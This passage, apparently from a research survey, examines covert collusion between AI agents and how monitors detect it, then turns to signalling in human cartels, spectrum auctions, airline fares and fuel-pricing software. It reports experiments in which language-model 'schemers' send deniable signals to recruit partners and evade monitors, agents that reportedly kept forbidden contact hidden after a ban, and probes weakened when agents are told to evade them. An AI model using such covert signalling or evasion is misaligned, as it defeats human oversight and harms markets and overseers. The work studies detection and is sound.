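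Each schemer could privately name one suspected partner and could not change its choice. A trial succeeded if the two schemers named each other. In one condition, the schemers received advice to send ambiguous signals that also made sense as part of the task, and in the other they received only the goal. The table shows success rates over 30 trials per entry:

| Model | Advice on signalling | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
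|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 70% | 43% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 90% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Both schemers name someone at random | – | 25% | 6% | 3% |

Without advice, Claude and GPT-5.1 did worse than random guessing. The schemers' private notes suggest that this was because Claude often avoided signalling due to the risk of detection, and GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other schemer to reveal itself. Claude's high scores with advice show that it could signal. A low score in an unguided test may therefore reflect caution or a lack of initiative, and a small change in the instructions can remove both.

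Because the researchers assigned the goal, the experiment measures whether agents can find a partner, not whether they would look for one. Random guessing may also be too low a baseline, since two schemers could name each other simply because both talked the most. In a control with one schemer among three agents, the models differed widely in how well they recognized that no partner existed.

No ordinary colleague reported a schemer. Monitors did better, but with a 5% false-positive rate on ordinary agents, they caught only 17–45% of Gemini's successful pairs in the condition without advice.

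A further experiment suggests that monitors sometimes understand a signal but hesitate to act on it. A schemer and a known accomplice each start with 40 points and can spend 10 to take part in a theft from a third agent. Before any deduction, each ends with 80 if both take part, and a schemer that acts alone ends with 30. An observer reads the schemer's message and can deduct up to 35 points from the schemer. For example, if a direct proposal always recruits the accomplice but leads the observer to deduct 30 points, the schemer ends with 50. If a vague proposal recruits the accomplice 80% of the time and leads to a deduction of 15, the schemer ends with 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 − 15 = 55 on average. The schemer does better with a vague proposal when the deduction falls by more than the schemer loses, on average, from failed recruitment.

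Kaushik and colleagues found this pattern when schemers chose among ready-made messages. Accomplices joined almost as often after a vague message as after a direct one, while observers deducted less. In their written reasoning, the observers identified the vague message as an attempt to collude in 81–99% of cases, but when they held back, they mentioned that the schemer could deny it. Models were less successful at writing such messages themselves. Over 50 rounds with feedback, schemers based on Claude and Gemini became less direct and earned more, while those based on GPT-5.1 gained little.

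### Strange wording is not the same as secrecy

Agents' language can also become hard to follow without any attempt to hide. In this process, called drift, wording becomes shorter or stranger because the participants no longer need the full version. If sellers A and B abbreviate their delivery notices for a hundred rounds, an outsider may not be able to read them, but a list of the abbreviations restores the full meaning. A notice that carries a hidden signal remains readable, and a list of abbreviations would not reveal the signal. The sentences in the signalling game were also plain English, so a monitor that looks only for unreadable text would have missed them.

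Coverage of a simulation by the company Emergence shows how easily drift in agents' language can be mistaken for concealment. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (September 2026) presented the results as a secret language, while Angelo's *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (2026) emphasized collusion. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the company ran eight simulated worlds with ten agents each. Seven worlds used a single model and the eighth mixed several. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real news, and nobody asked them to invent a language. Most worlds ran for 16 days.

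The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on the full report, puts the share of unclear messages at 40% in the Gemini world, 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world. Other language models estimated whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning, so the figures do not show how many messages people tried and failed to understand. According to the report, shared jargon alone is not evidence of deliberate concealment.

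Much of the vocabulary had an ordinary use. La Nación mentions "cold read", which agents in the mixed world used 1,472 times for an independent check that settles a dispute. People who work together also coin terms that newcomers have to learn. The agents wrote for readers who knew the same history, while the judges were asked how clear the messages would be to an outsider. In the Qwen and Mistral worlds, which had the same rules, the share of unclear messages almost always stayed below 5%, so a model's writing style may matter as much as interaction within a group. Scoring text that each model writes alone would help separate these effects.

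Drift can still weaken oversight, because a monitor that cannot follow the jargon may miss an open agreement as easily as a hidden one. The monitor can learn the jargon by reading the conversation from the start or asking agents to define their terms. Asking is less reliable when agents are hiding something, because they have a reason to give a misleading definition.

Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, also reports that agents tried to conceal their activities, according to the researchers. Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* gives an example from the Claude world, where agents reportedly changed their wording after a ban on outside contact and continued the contact in secret. If this account is accurate, it is better evidence of hiding than any share of unclear messages, because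 the agents changed their wording when a rule gave them a reason to, and kept doing what the rule forbade.

These claims need independent confirmation. Emergence, a startup that Barkley says helps small businesses build AI applications, ran the simulation and published the results itself. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who all work at the company, introduced the platform in an earlier paper as a way to observe how agents' behaviour drifts over weeks. The simulation had only one world per model, so a change of wording after a ban could also be a coincidence. Researchers could test this by copying the world just before the ban, running some copies with the ban and some without, and comparing how often the agents abandon the old wording.

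## Tests for hidden signals

Strange wording is weak evidence of a hidden signal, as the Emergence simulation showed, so monitors need other tests. Which tests a monitor can run depends on whether it can see only the messages or also the receivers' reactions, the agents' behaviour over many runs, or the computations inside the models.

### What an alarm is worth

A collusion test's detection rate is the share of colluding groups that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest groups that it flags. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 pairs of agents collude, and that a test has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 colluding pairs and 495 of the 9,900 honest pairs, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

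Because honest pairs are so common, reducing false alarms helps more than improving detection. Catching all 100 colluding pairs would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 48%. Researchers therefore often report a test's detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. They also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random colluding run scores higher than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A test with a high AUROC can still miss most colluding runs when the false-alarm rate has to be low.

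### Reading the messages alone

The simplest monitor is a second language model that reads the transcript. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested such judges on simulated committees of three to eight agents. The agents discuss a case for four rounds, then vote between two options, one of which the evidence supports. In some runs, a secret instruction tells one or more agents to steer the committee towards the other option. The judge reads the public discussion and answers whether each agent is secretly coordinating. The probability it assigns to "yes" is that agent's score.

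Two judges, based on Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B, both reached an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. Successful collusion is visible in the vote itself, so a rule that flags every committee with a vote for the wrong option reaches 0.99 without using the discussion. Before the vote, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the judges caught 10% and 25% of the attempts, respectively.

To find out whether the judges had misread the messages or the messages contained little evidence, Mohsin and Rahman had a model label which option each message argued for. Three people independently labelled 60 of the messages, and their majority agreed with the model on 97%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.93. Labelling which option a message argues for is easier than deciding whether agents collude, as raters did for Colosseum's judge. A judge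 that agrees with people can also be wrong, since both may miss the same hidden signal. Simulations provide a better check because the researchers know which agents received the instruction.

In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the wrong option in public before the vote. A classifier that used only the labels caught 5% of all attempts. Mohsin and Rahman's better judge caught 25%, and a simple word-count classifier caught 20%, so tone or phrasing must contain some evidence that the labels leave out. The 5% cannot be an upper limit for any reader of the public discussion, although Mohsin and Rahman treat it as one.

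A truthful, ordinary message can also be a signal. Suppose seller A can mention either of two true facts in a delivery notice, and seller B has learned to predict A's next price from which one A mentions. Each notice is accurate and on topic, so a monitor that checks notices one by one finds nothing wrong. Paraphrasing the notice does not remove the signal either, because the paraphrase still mentions the same fact. A monitor can look for evidence of the signal by comparing A's notices with the sellers' later prices.

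*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* includes a blackjack task in which one player signals information about the cards to another through ordinary table talk. Strong Claude models acting as judges could not tell colluding tables from honest ones unless they had first seen examples of that kind of signalling. When the examples came from committee discussions instead, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding tables.

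### Comparing a partner with an outsider

If the wording of a message contains a code, changing the wording should affect how the intended partner reacts, but not how an agent that doesn't know the code reacts. Denamganaï (2026) tests for this in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*. The test builds on positive listening, which is evidence that a message changed what its receiver did, but it changes only the wording and compares the partner's reaction with an outsider's.

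The test uses the double auction of Agrawal and colleagues in a smaller form, with three sellers, three buyers and ten hourly rounds. All agents are based on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the markets with a code, sellers A and B have a private instruction under which the first letter of A's message tells B to keep or lower its asking price. A script supplies A's messages, which are short remarks about the market. Each remark has two versions with the same meaning and different first letters. The test then works as follows:

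1. The researcher takes a prompt that B received during the run, including A's latest message.
2. Another model rewrites A's message, keeping its meaning and changing its wording.
3. Fresh copies of B's model answer the prompt ten times with the original message, in two sets of five, and five times with the rewritten one.
4. An outsider answers the same prompts. It is a copy of the same model with B's role and the public history, but without B's private instruction, memory and notes.
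5. The researcher sorts each answer by whether it lowers, keeps or raises B's previous asking price, or withdraws the offer.

The shift between two sets of answers is the total variation distance,

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

where *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*) are the shares of answer *a* in the two sets. Suppose B keeps its price in four of five answers to the original message and lowers it in one, and that these numbers reverse after the rewrite. The shift is 0.6. If the two sets of answers to the original differ by 0.2, that much is ordinary randomness, which leaves 0.4. If the outsider's corrected shift is 0, the gap between partner and outsider is 0.4.

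Denamganaï ran 50 markets, ten of each kind, and replayed 40 rounds for each row of the table below. The last two rows come from the same ten markets. For comparison, a judge based on Claude Haiku 5.5 read all sellers' messages.

| Kind of market | Gap between partner and outsider | 95% interval | Markets flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
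| Bonus on joint profit, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Same bonus, A states its plan openly | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Same bonus, code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, and A's stated plan agrees with it | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, and A's stated plan contradicts it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

The gap was large in every kind of market with a code and near zero in the others. These results are averages over ten markets, and Denamganaï does not report how many individual pairs a threshold would correctly or wrongly flag. The 30 markets without a code would also be too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%.

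The result depends on the rewriting model changing the wording without changing the meaning. A judge model classified the meaning as intact in all 80 rewritten messages from the first two kinds of market that Denamganaï ran and in 151 of 160 from the rest. The first letter changed in 76 of the 80 and in all 160 of the others. However, the judge was the same model that had rewritten the messages, and in an earlier check it had recognized only 81% of pairs with the same meaning.

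A gap near zero would mean little if the outsider ignored messages, so Denamganaï also replaced A's messages with ones that had different meanings. Where A stated its plan openly, the swap shifted the outsider's choices by 0.05 (interval 0.003 to 0.10), so the outsider reacted to the content, but only slightly. An agent in a market may understand a competitor's message and still distrust it.

The judge answered "no" in all 50 markets when it read only A's messages. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets without planted collusion. Some of those flags may be correct, because the sellers in those markets openly discussed minimum prices without being told to. The test and the judge detect different things, since sellers can collude openly without using a code.

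The partner-and-outsider test cannot detect a code that depends on which true fact a message mentions, because rewriting preserves the fact. It also changes only the latest message, so it would miss a signal spread over several rounds. An outsider running on the same model may share some of the pair's conventions, which would shrink the gap. Two teammates with a harmless private shorthand could also produce a positive gap, so a positive gap shows that the agents use a private code but not that they use it to collude.

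### Statistics over many runs

Replaying prompts requires access to them, which a monitor lacks when the agents belong to different companies. The monitor may still be able to watch the same agents over many runs. In the base-rate example, requiring a second alarm from the same test on new runs would leave 81 colluding pairs and about 25 honest ones, so 77% of the pairs flagged twice would be colluding. This assumes that the errors in the two tests are independent, but an honest pair with an unusual style could trigger the alarm every time.

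*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for covert collusion between agents. Steganalysis means looking for statistical traces of a hidden message without decoding it. The detector uses the agents' messages, the timing of their actions and their calls to tools, such as a program for submitting bids.

A test for hidden signals can use mutual information, which measures how much an agent's output reveals about a later outcome. Suppose supplier A's bids come in two equally common forms. If supplier B wins 80% of the auctions after one form and 20% after the other, the form of A's bid gives 0.28 bits of information about whether B wins. An observer couldn't detect this pattern from one auction but could from a hundred. Honest suppliers can produce the same pattern if both respond to the same change in demand.

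A permutation test checks whether it matters which agent did what. The detector calculates a statistic, then shuffles the agents' identities many times, recalculating the statistic each time. If the real value is 0.30, and the shuffled values average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the real value is four standard deviations above the shuffled average. The detector combines such measures with changes in wording, timing and tool use into a single score.

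The detector sets its alarm threshold using control groups that do not collude. With 1,000 control groups and a false-alarm limit of 1%, only the ten highest control scores exceed the threshold. A limit of 0.1% would depend on a single group, so strict limits require many control runs. The method also assumes that new honest groups behave like the control groups. Mohsin and Rahman found that this assumption can fail for a different kind of detector. When they moved it between committee votes and code reviews, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

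Some signals are too faint for any detector of this kind. If *α* is the false-alarm rate and *ε* the relative entropy between honest and signalling behaviour, measured with natural logarithms, then

$$\text{detection rate} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

With *α* at 1% and *ε* at 0.005, no test can detect more than 6% of cases from one decision. Over 100 independent decisions, *ε* totals 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%. If the monitor sees only half the messages, the limit falls to about 36%. An actual detector may do much worse.

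Ghanem also plans to test the detector repeatedly as the agents change their signals in response, and to report its performance after each round of changes. The paper describes how to build and calibrate a detector, but it labels the numbers in its result tables as illustrative placeholders, so it provides no evidence of how many colluding groups the detector would catch or how well it would work when agents adapt.

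### Probes on the models' internal activity

A monitor that runs the models itself can look inside them. As a language model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns in the activations distinguish two groups, here colluding and honest agents. For a linear probe, the agent's score is

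$$s = z \cdot d$$

where *z* is the list of activations after rescaling and *d* is a list of weights that the probe has learned.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduces NARCBench, a set of tasks for testing such probes on groups of agents. The training part has 50 scenarios in which four agents vote as a committee. Each scenario is run both with and without two colluders. The probe scores every agent, and a second step combines the scores. One rule for combining them takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1 give 1.95 − 0.05 = 1.9.

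The AUROC was 1.00 for all four language models on committee scenarios from subject areas that the probe had not seen in training. On the blackjack task, the best rule for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00 without further training. Six other kinds of scenario, including code review and stock manipulation, were harder. With Llama-3.1-70B and a 1% false-alarm limit, the best rule caught only 38% of colluding runs. This part had 36 honest runs, so the 1% limit allowed no false alarms, but zero in 36 is still compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

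### Instruction or decision

In NARCBench's own scenarios, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding refusers, agents that received the same instruction and a note that they had declined it. A probe trained in the NARCBench way did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt a second published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

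They then trained a new probe with refusers among its honest examples. Before the vote, it caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text and recalculated the activations, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61, so the probe had mostly learned to recognize that text. It also flagged 59% of the runs in which the colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the wrong option.

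To isolate the decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave other agents the same instruction and let each choose whether to follow it. A probe trained only on these choices could not rely on the instruction, because every agent had received it. On new scenarios, the probe separated agents that joined from agents that refused with an AUROC of 0.98. After the instruction was gone, it also distinguished colluders from agents that had refused earlier, with an AUROC of 0.73. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision. Used as a monitor, the best version of this probe caught 45% of attempts with a false alarm rate of 1%, and more training examples did not help.

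The table applies these results to 10,000 groups, of which 100 collude:

| Test | Colluding groups caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better judge, before the vote | 25 | 99 | 20% |
| NARCBench probe, new kinds of scenario | 38 | 99 | 28% |
| Probe trained on decisions | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86 | 99 | 46% |
| Same probe, 0.1% false alarms | 70 | 10 | 88% |

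The best-looking results, in the last two rows, come from a probe that mostly recognizes the instruction. This probe would be of little use to an operator who wrote the agents' instructions, but it could help if an attacker had slipped an instruction into an agent's input.

The probe also weakens when agents know about it. When the researchers told all agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal state, the probe's detection rate fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Most of the drop occurred because the probe gave all agents lower scores, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. Agents trained against the probe, rather than only prompted as these were, might evade it more successfully.

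### Planted collusion

Most of the collusion in these studies was planted by the experimenters. Denamganaï gave the partner the code and scripted the other seller's messages, and the colluders in NARCBench followed instructions. Even the agents that could choose freely had been invited to collude. In one experiment without such instructions, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into the models' weights, using replies from agents that had colluded under instruction. The probe trained with refusers distinguished these agents from honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), but at its original threshold it also flagged 21–28% of the runs without the goal.

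Both groups of researchers also tried their probes on the task in which agents accept each other's work without the complete log and nobody tells them to collude. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* used 480 episodes, and at least one agent colluded in 229 of them. Three of the five ways of combining the activations did no better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. In Mohsin and Rahman's test, on episodes released by the task's creators, the probe scored no better than chance (0.50), while a simple classifier of the words in the agents' messages reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the arrangement openly.

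A judge in the NARCBench study found such reasoning in only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes, but it read the agents' justifications and private reflections, and the episodes came from different runs. The study leaves open whether the agents colluded deliberately or judged badly. In either case, probes trained on planted collusion may find little, because an agent that gradually stops checking its partner's work has no secret instruction for them to detect.

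## Signalling through prices and bids in real markets

Unlike most of the colluding agents in the detection studies, human sellers collude without being told to. Economists have observed this among paid volunteers in laboratory markets and have found signs of coordination in the bids, fares and fuel prices of real firms.

### What chat adds in a laboratory market

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, studied markets of two, four, six or eight firms, each run by a student. In every period, each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100. The firm with the lowest price served all 300 simulated customers, and firms that tied for lowest shared the sales. Production cost nothing, so competition drives the price to 0 or 1, while a monopolist would charge 100. The selling price divided by 100 is therefore nearly equal to the profit-gain index.

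Most groups played 29 periods without contact, then 24 periods with a minute of typed chat before each decision. Only a group's own members could read its chat.

| Firms | Selling price without chat | Selling price with chat | Discount factor that collusion requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 0.88 |

All 24 groups sold at higher prices once they could chat. The average rise was largest with four firms, about 75, against 43 for two firms and 54 for eight. Pairs already did fairly well without talking, while large groups had trouble getting every firm to comply even with chat. There were only six groups of each size, so the ranking is uncertain, and even the difference between four firms and two falls just short of statistical significance. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel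 Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) repeated the comparison in markets where firms choose quantities. They argue that conditions that favour collusion may make a cartel less likely, because firms that already coordinate silently have less to gain from talking.

The last column of the table follows from the market's rules. A firm that undercuts takes the whole market once instead of a share of 1/*n* in every period, so *n* firms can sustain collusion only if the discount factor is at least (*n* − 1)/*n*. From the 21st period on, each period had a 5/6 chance of being followed by another, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.83. That is too low for eight firms, yet with chat they sold at 55 on average, which the threat of lost profit alone cannot explain.

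Firms without chat also tried to signal through their prices. In the eight-firm markets, firms posted an average price of 29, but customers paid only 1.1. Fonseca and Normann attribute the gap mainly to firms posting high prices as a signal to the others. One firm ignoring the signal was enough to keep the selling price low.

In 14 of the 24 groups, the firms agreed on a price of 100 in their first chat, and all of them charged it. In five groups, the firms repeatedly took turns charging 99 while the rest charged 100, and nobody broke these arrangements. Firms also used the chat to settle disputes. In 19 cases, a firm undercut a common price of 100 by one unit, and in eight of them the group prevented a further fall, sometimes by letting the injured firm charge the lower price next. Threats were rare, and some were empty. In one eight-firm market, a firm threatened a price war after the first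 undercut, but the group forgave the undercutting for three more periods. Two firms then dropped their prices to zero, and the cartel did not recover.

To find out what happens when chat ends, Fonseca and Normann ran six more four-firm groups that could chat in the first phase but not the second. These groups sold at 89.0 with chat and 67.0 after losing it, compared with 6.0 for four-firm groups that had never talked. Groups that could not chat in either phase sold at 2.8 and then 5.7, so practice does not explain the difference. Prices fell over time after the chat ended, however, and the groups varied widely. The language-model sellers in *Sticky Collusion* similarly kept their asking prices after losing their chat history. For both kinds of seller, removing a channel after they have used it is much less effective than never providing one.

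### Which messages deter cheating

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, examined what sellers need to tell each other to collude. Pairs of students chose a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. In the first period, students earned 60 points each if both chose the high price, but a student who chose the medium price against a high one earned 114, a gain of 54 from cheating. In the second period, they earned 120 each if both chose the high price, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low. A cheater punished with medium prices therefore loses 30 points, less than the 54 gained by cheating. Only low prices, which take away 90, are a deterrent.

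The students played this game up to 20 times, with a new partner each time. They could not communicate in the first ten games, and by the tenth only 4% chose the high price in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then gave different groups different channels:

| Channel from game 11 on | High prices in the first period |
|---|---|
| Menu of proposals for the first period | Rose at first, then almost disappeared |
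| Menu that also covers the second period, including punishments | Rose at first, then fell to 12% |
| Free chat before the first period | Rose at first, fell until game 17, then recovered to 72% |
| Free chat before each period | High throughout |

The second menu let students threaten to charge the low price, which is the threat that works, but 90% of the explicit threats sent through it named the medium price, which is too mild. In free chat, every explicit threat named the low price. Receiving such a threat before the first period reduced the probability of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points when students could chat only then. Receiving a promise had no measurable effect, although students who sent one cheated less often themselves. A monitor that searches a log for proposals of high prices would therefore miss the threats, which did the most to sustain those prices.

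According to standard theory, chat between periods should have undermined collusion, because a cheater can talk the partner out of a costly punishment. Many cheaters did so, but 73% of the cheated students also scolded their partners, often harshly. Cooper and Kühn infer that most students kept their agreements to avoid being scolded, although the minority who were scolded kept cheating at about the same rate. Cooper and Kühn doubt that the effect would be the same in firms, where people decide in groups and may not see breaking a price agreement as morally wrong.

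The menus are the most useful part of this experiment for simulation designers. They made collusion collapse, even though one menu contained every message a stable agreement needed. Language-model agents might choose from such a menu more skilfully than the students did, so the result would need to be tested on them.

### Market numbers in the last digits of a bid

Experimenters know exactly who talked to whom, while data on real cartels cover only those that were caught and prosecuted. The American spectrum auctions avoid part of this problem because the record contains every bid. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies, sold many licences at once over many rounds. After each round it published all bids and the bidders' names, and the auction ended when nobody raised any bid.

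Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, analysed the auction of August 1996 to January 1997, in which 153 registered bidders competed for 1,479 licences in 493 numbered markets. Bidders often bid millions of dollars but could specify the amount to the dollar, so they could end a bid with a three-digit market number at almost no cost.

In one auction, the telephone companies US West and McLeod kept outbidding each other for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod also held the highest bid in Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000. In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, using Rochester's market number as the last three digits to show McLeod why it was under attack there. McLeod had to raise its bid to $345,000 to recover Waterloo, and it bid for Rochester again. US West then bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's licences, in Marshalltown,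 Iowa, and placed the winning bid for Rochester in the same round.

Such a bid combines a proposal with a punishment. Its digits identify the market that the rival should leave, and the bid makes the rival pay more elsewhere until it does. The punishment also works without the digits if the context is clear. While NextWave and NorthCoast were competing for Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the highest bid for about a hundred rounds. NextWave recovered Harrisburg at a higher price and made no further bid for Canton. The ending "011" meant nothing in this case. NorthCoast used it in many bids as a kind of signature, so a monitor that flagged every unusual ending would have raised many false alarms.

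Cramton and Schwartz therefore searched for a sequence of events. A bid counted as possible retaliation if the bidder had shown no interest in that market for ten rounds, had just been outbid for another licence by the rival it was now bidding against, and was still bidding for that other licence. Among 23,157 bids, the search found 559 candidates from round 40 onwards, and the researchers confirmed 37 episodes by hand. Bidders used market numbers in 23 of these, and 12 of the 23 succeeded, meaning that the signalling bidder soon placed the winning bid for the licence it wanted. Of the 14 episodes without numbers, seven succeeded. The market numbers made the signals easier for researchers to find but did not noticeably raise the success rate, although the search left out some of the signals that worked fastest.

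The effect on prices is harder to establish. The six bidders who regularly used these signals won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. On the two blocks of licences open to firms of any size, they paid $2.50 per resident, while other bidders paid $4.34. Yet licences won after a successful signal were not appreciably cheaper than similar ones. Cramton and Schwartz explain that bidders signalled where competition was fiercest, which would hide a discount, and that the threat of retaliation may have lowered prices even where nobody had to carry it out. Both explanations are plausible, but the six bidders may also have paid less because they differed from the rest in other ways. Cramton and Schwartz state that the apparent signals could be coincidental and make no claim about what any bidder intended.

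### Fixed bid amounts and hidden names

The FCC later stopped bidders from freely choosing the digits of their bids. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) reports that from the FCC's sixteenth auction onwards, bidders had to choose from a short menu of amounts, with nine per licence in two of the large auctions that followed. A bidder choosing among nine amounts can still convey about three bits of information, but can no longer spell out a market number in a single bid.

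Bidders could still retaliate after this change. In a 2006 auction with such menus, T-Mobile had long held the highest bid for a licence covering Hawaii when a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile reclaimed Hawaii and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had led since round 62. T-Mobile made no other bid for Columbia in the auction. Cavalier took Columbia back in the next round and never bid for Hawaii again. The menu prevented bidders from hiding messages in the digits of their bids, but T-Mobile's choice of which licence to bid for, and when, conveyed the same warning.

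To give this kind of warning, a bidder must know whom to attack. The FCC considered hiding bidders' names in the 2006 auction, but planned to publish them if the bidders' combined capacity to bid was at least three times what was on offer. The ratio was 3.04, so the FCC published the names. In the 2008 auction of frequencies around 700 MHz, the FCC showed only the highest bid for each licence until the auction ended. Some companies objected, including MetroPCS, which argued that small firms need to know who else is bidding to reassure their lenders about what a licence is worth.

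Bajari and Yeo counted retaliatory bids and unusually large bid increases in four auctions held between 1995 and 2008. They conclude that the data suggest the new rules did limit tacit collusion, but they call the exercise simple and limited because the licences and the industry changed along with the rules. Revenue is no better as a test, because prices differed so much between auctions with the same menu and disclosure rules that the difference would hide any effect of the rules. The auctions of 2000 and 2006 both used menus of nine bid amounts and made bidders' names public, but the price per unit of spectrum and population was $4.18 in the first and $0.54 in the second.

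A simulation could test the same changes one at a time. A designer could run otherwise identical auctions in which bidders may bid any amount, must choose from a menu of amounts, or must choose from a menu while their names are hidden. The designer could then count how often a bidder gives up a licence after a rival bids against that bidder on another one.

### Fares that nobody could buy yet

American airlines could signal in more detail through the fares they sent to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, a clearing house they jointly owned. The company passed the fares on to travel agents' booking systems and to all the other airlines. A fare could carry a first ticket date, before which nobody could buy it, and a last ticket date, after which it expired. Footnote codes attached these dates to particular fares.

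Suppose two airlines charge $200 on a route, and one files a fare of $220 with a first ticket date two weeks away. It loses no customers by filing, because it still sells tickets at $200 until then. If the other airline files the same fare with the same date, both let the increase take effect. If not, the first airline withdraws or postpones the increase. In the earlier two-seller market without messages, seller A had to forgo a profit of 12 to show that it wanted a high price. An airline that files a fare in advance makes the same proposal without forgoing any profit, so the filing works as cheap talk even though it is formally a price.

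Last ticket dates and footnote codes also let airlines link routes. An airline that disliked a rival's discount on one route could introduce a discount on a route that mattered to the rival, mark both with the same code, and give its own discount an early end date. The rival could read this as an offer to end both discounts together.

The US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the clearing house in December 1992. Two of the airlines settled at once and the others in 1994. The settlement prohibited first ticket dates, restricted last ticket dates largely to advertised sales, and barred the airlines from using codes to link fares or convey their plans. The airlines could still see each other's current fares, which customers and travel agents also needed.

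In a 2010 study, the economist Amalia Miller found that fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement. They may have risen because airlines found another way to make proposals. An airline could still raise a fare with immediate effect, wait a day or two to see whether its rivals followed, and withdraw the increase if they did not. The airline loses some sales this way, but fewer at a quiet time such as a weekend. The fall during the investigation may also have come more from the authorities' attention than from any change to the channel. Fares also depend on fuel costs, demand and the number of airlines, so a comparison over time cannot completely separate these explanations.

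### Pricing software at German petrol stations

In the auctions and the airline case, people decided what to signal. In a 2024 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu looked for the effect of pricing software at German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to a public database. The software became widely available to stations around 2017, but nobody published a list of those that used it.

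The researchers inferred that a station had adopted the software from sudden, lasting changes in its behaviour. They tracked how many times a day it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. If at least two of these measures shifted abruptly at about the same time, they classified the station as an adopter. Stations may adopt software because their local market is already changing, which would distort a simple comparison. The researchers therefore also predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, since a brand's head office often makes such decisions for reasons unrelated to one local market.

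The effect on margins (the retail price minus the wholesale cost) depended on local competition. After adopting, stations with local competitors raised their margins on average, while stations without any did not. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted.

This pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone, because software that only predicted demand more accurately should also have helped stations without competitors. In two-station markets, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. This delay is consistent with programs gradually learning to avoid price wars, as the simulated Q-learning sellers did, but also with managers slowly adjusting the software's settings after seeing how their rival responded.

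Field data of this kind have advantages that simulations lack. The firms had real money at stake, their costs and customers changed in ways that no designer had chosen, and the records cover years of trading. But the researchers never saw the programs, so they could not tell whether two neighbouring stations used the same software supplier, whether the software could learn, or whether anyone had told it to match the rival's price. They also could not test for punishment as simulation researchers do, by forcing one station to cut its price for a day and watching the other's response. That would require the stations to cooperate, or copies of their software to run against each other in a laboratory.

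## Agents that made their own message boards in 2026

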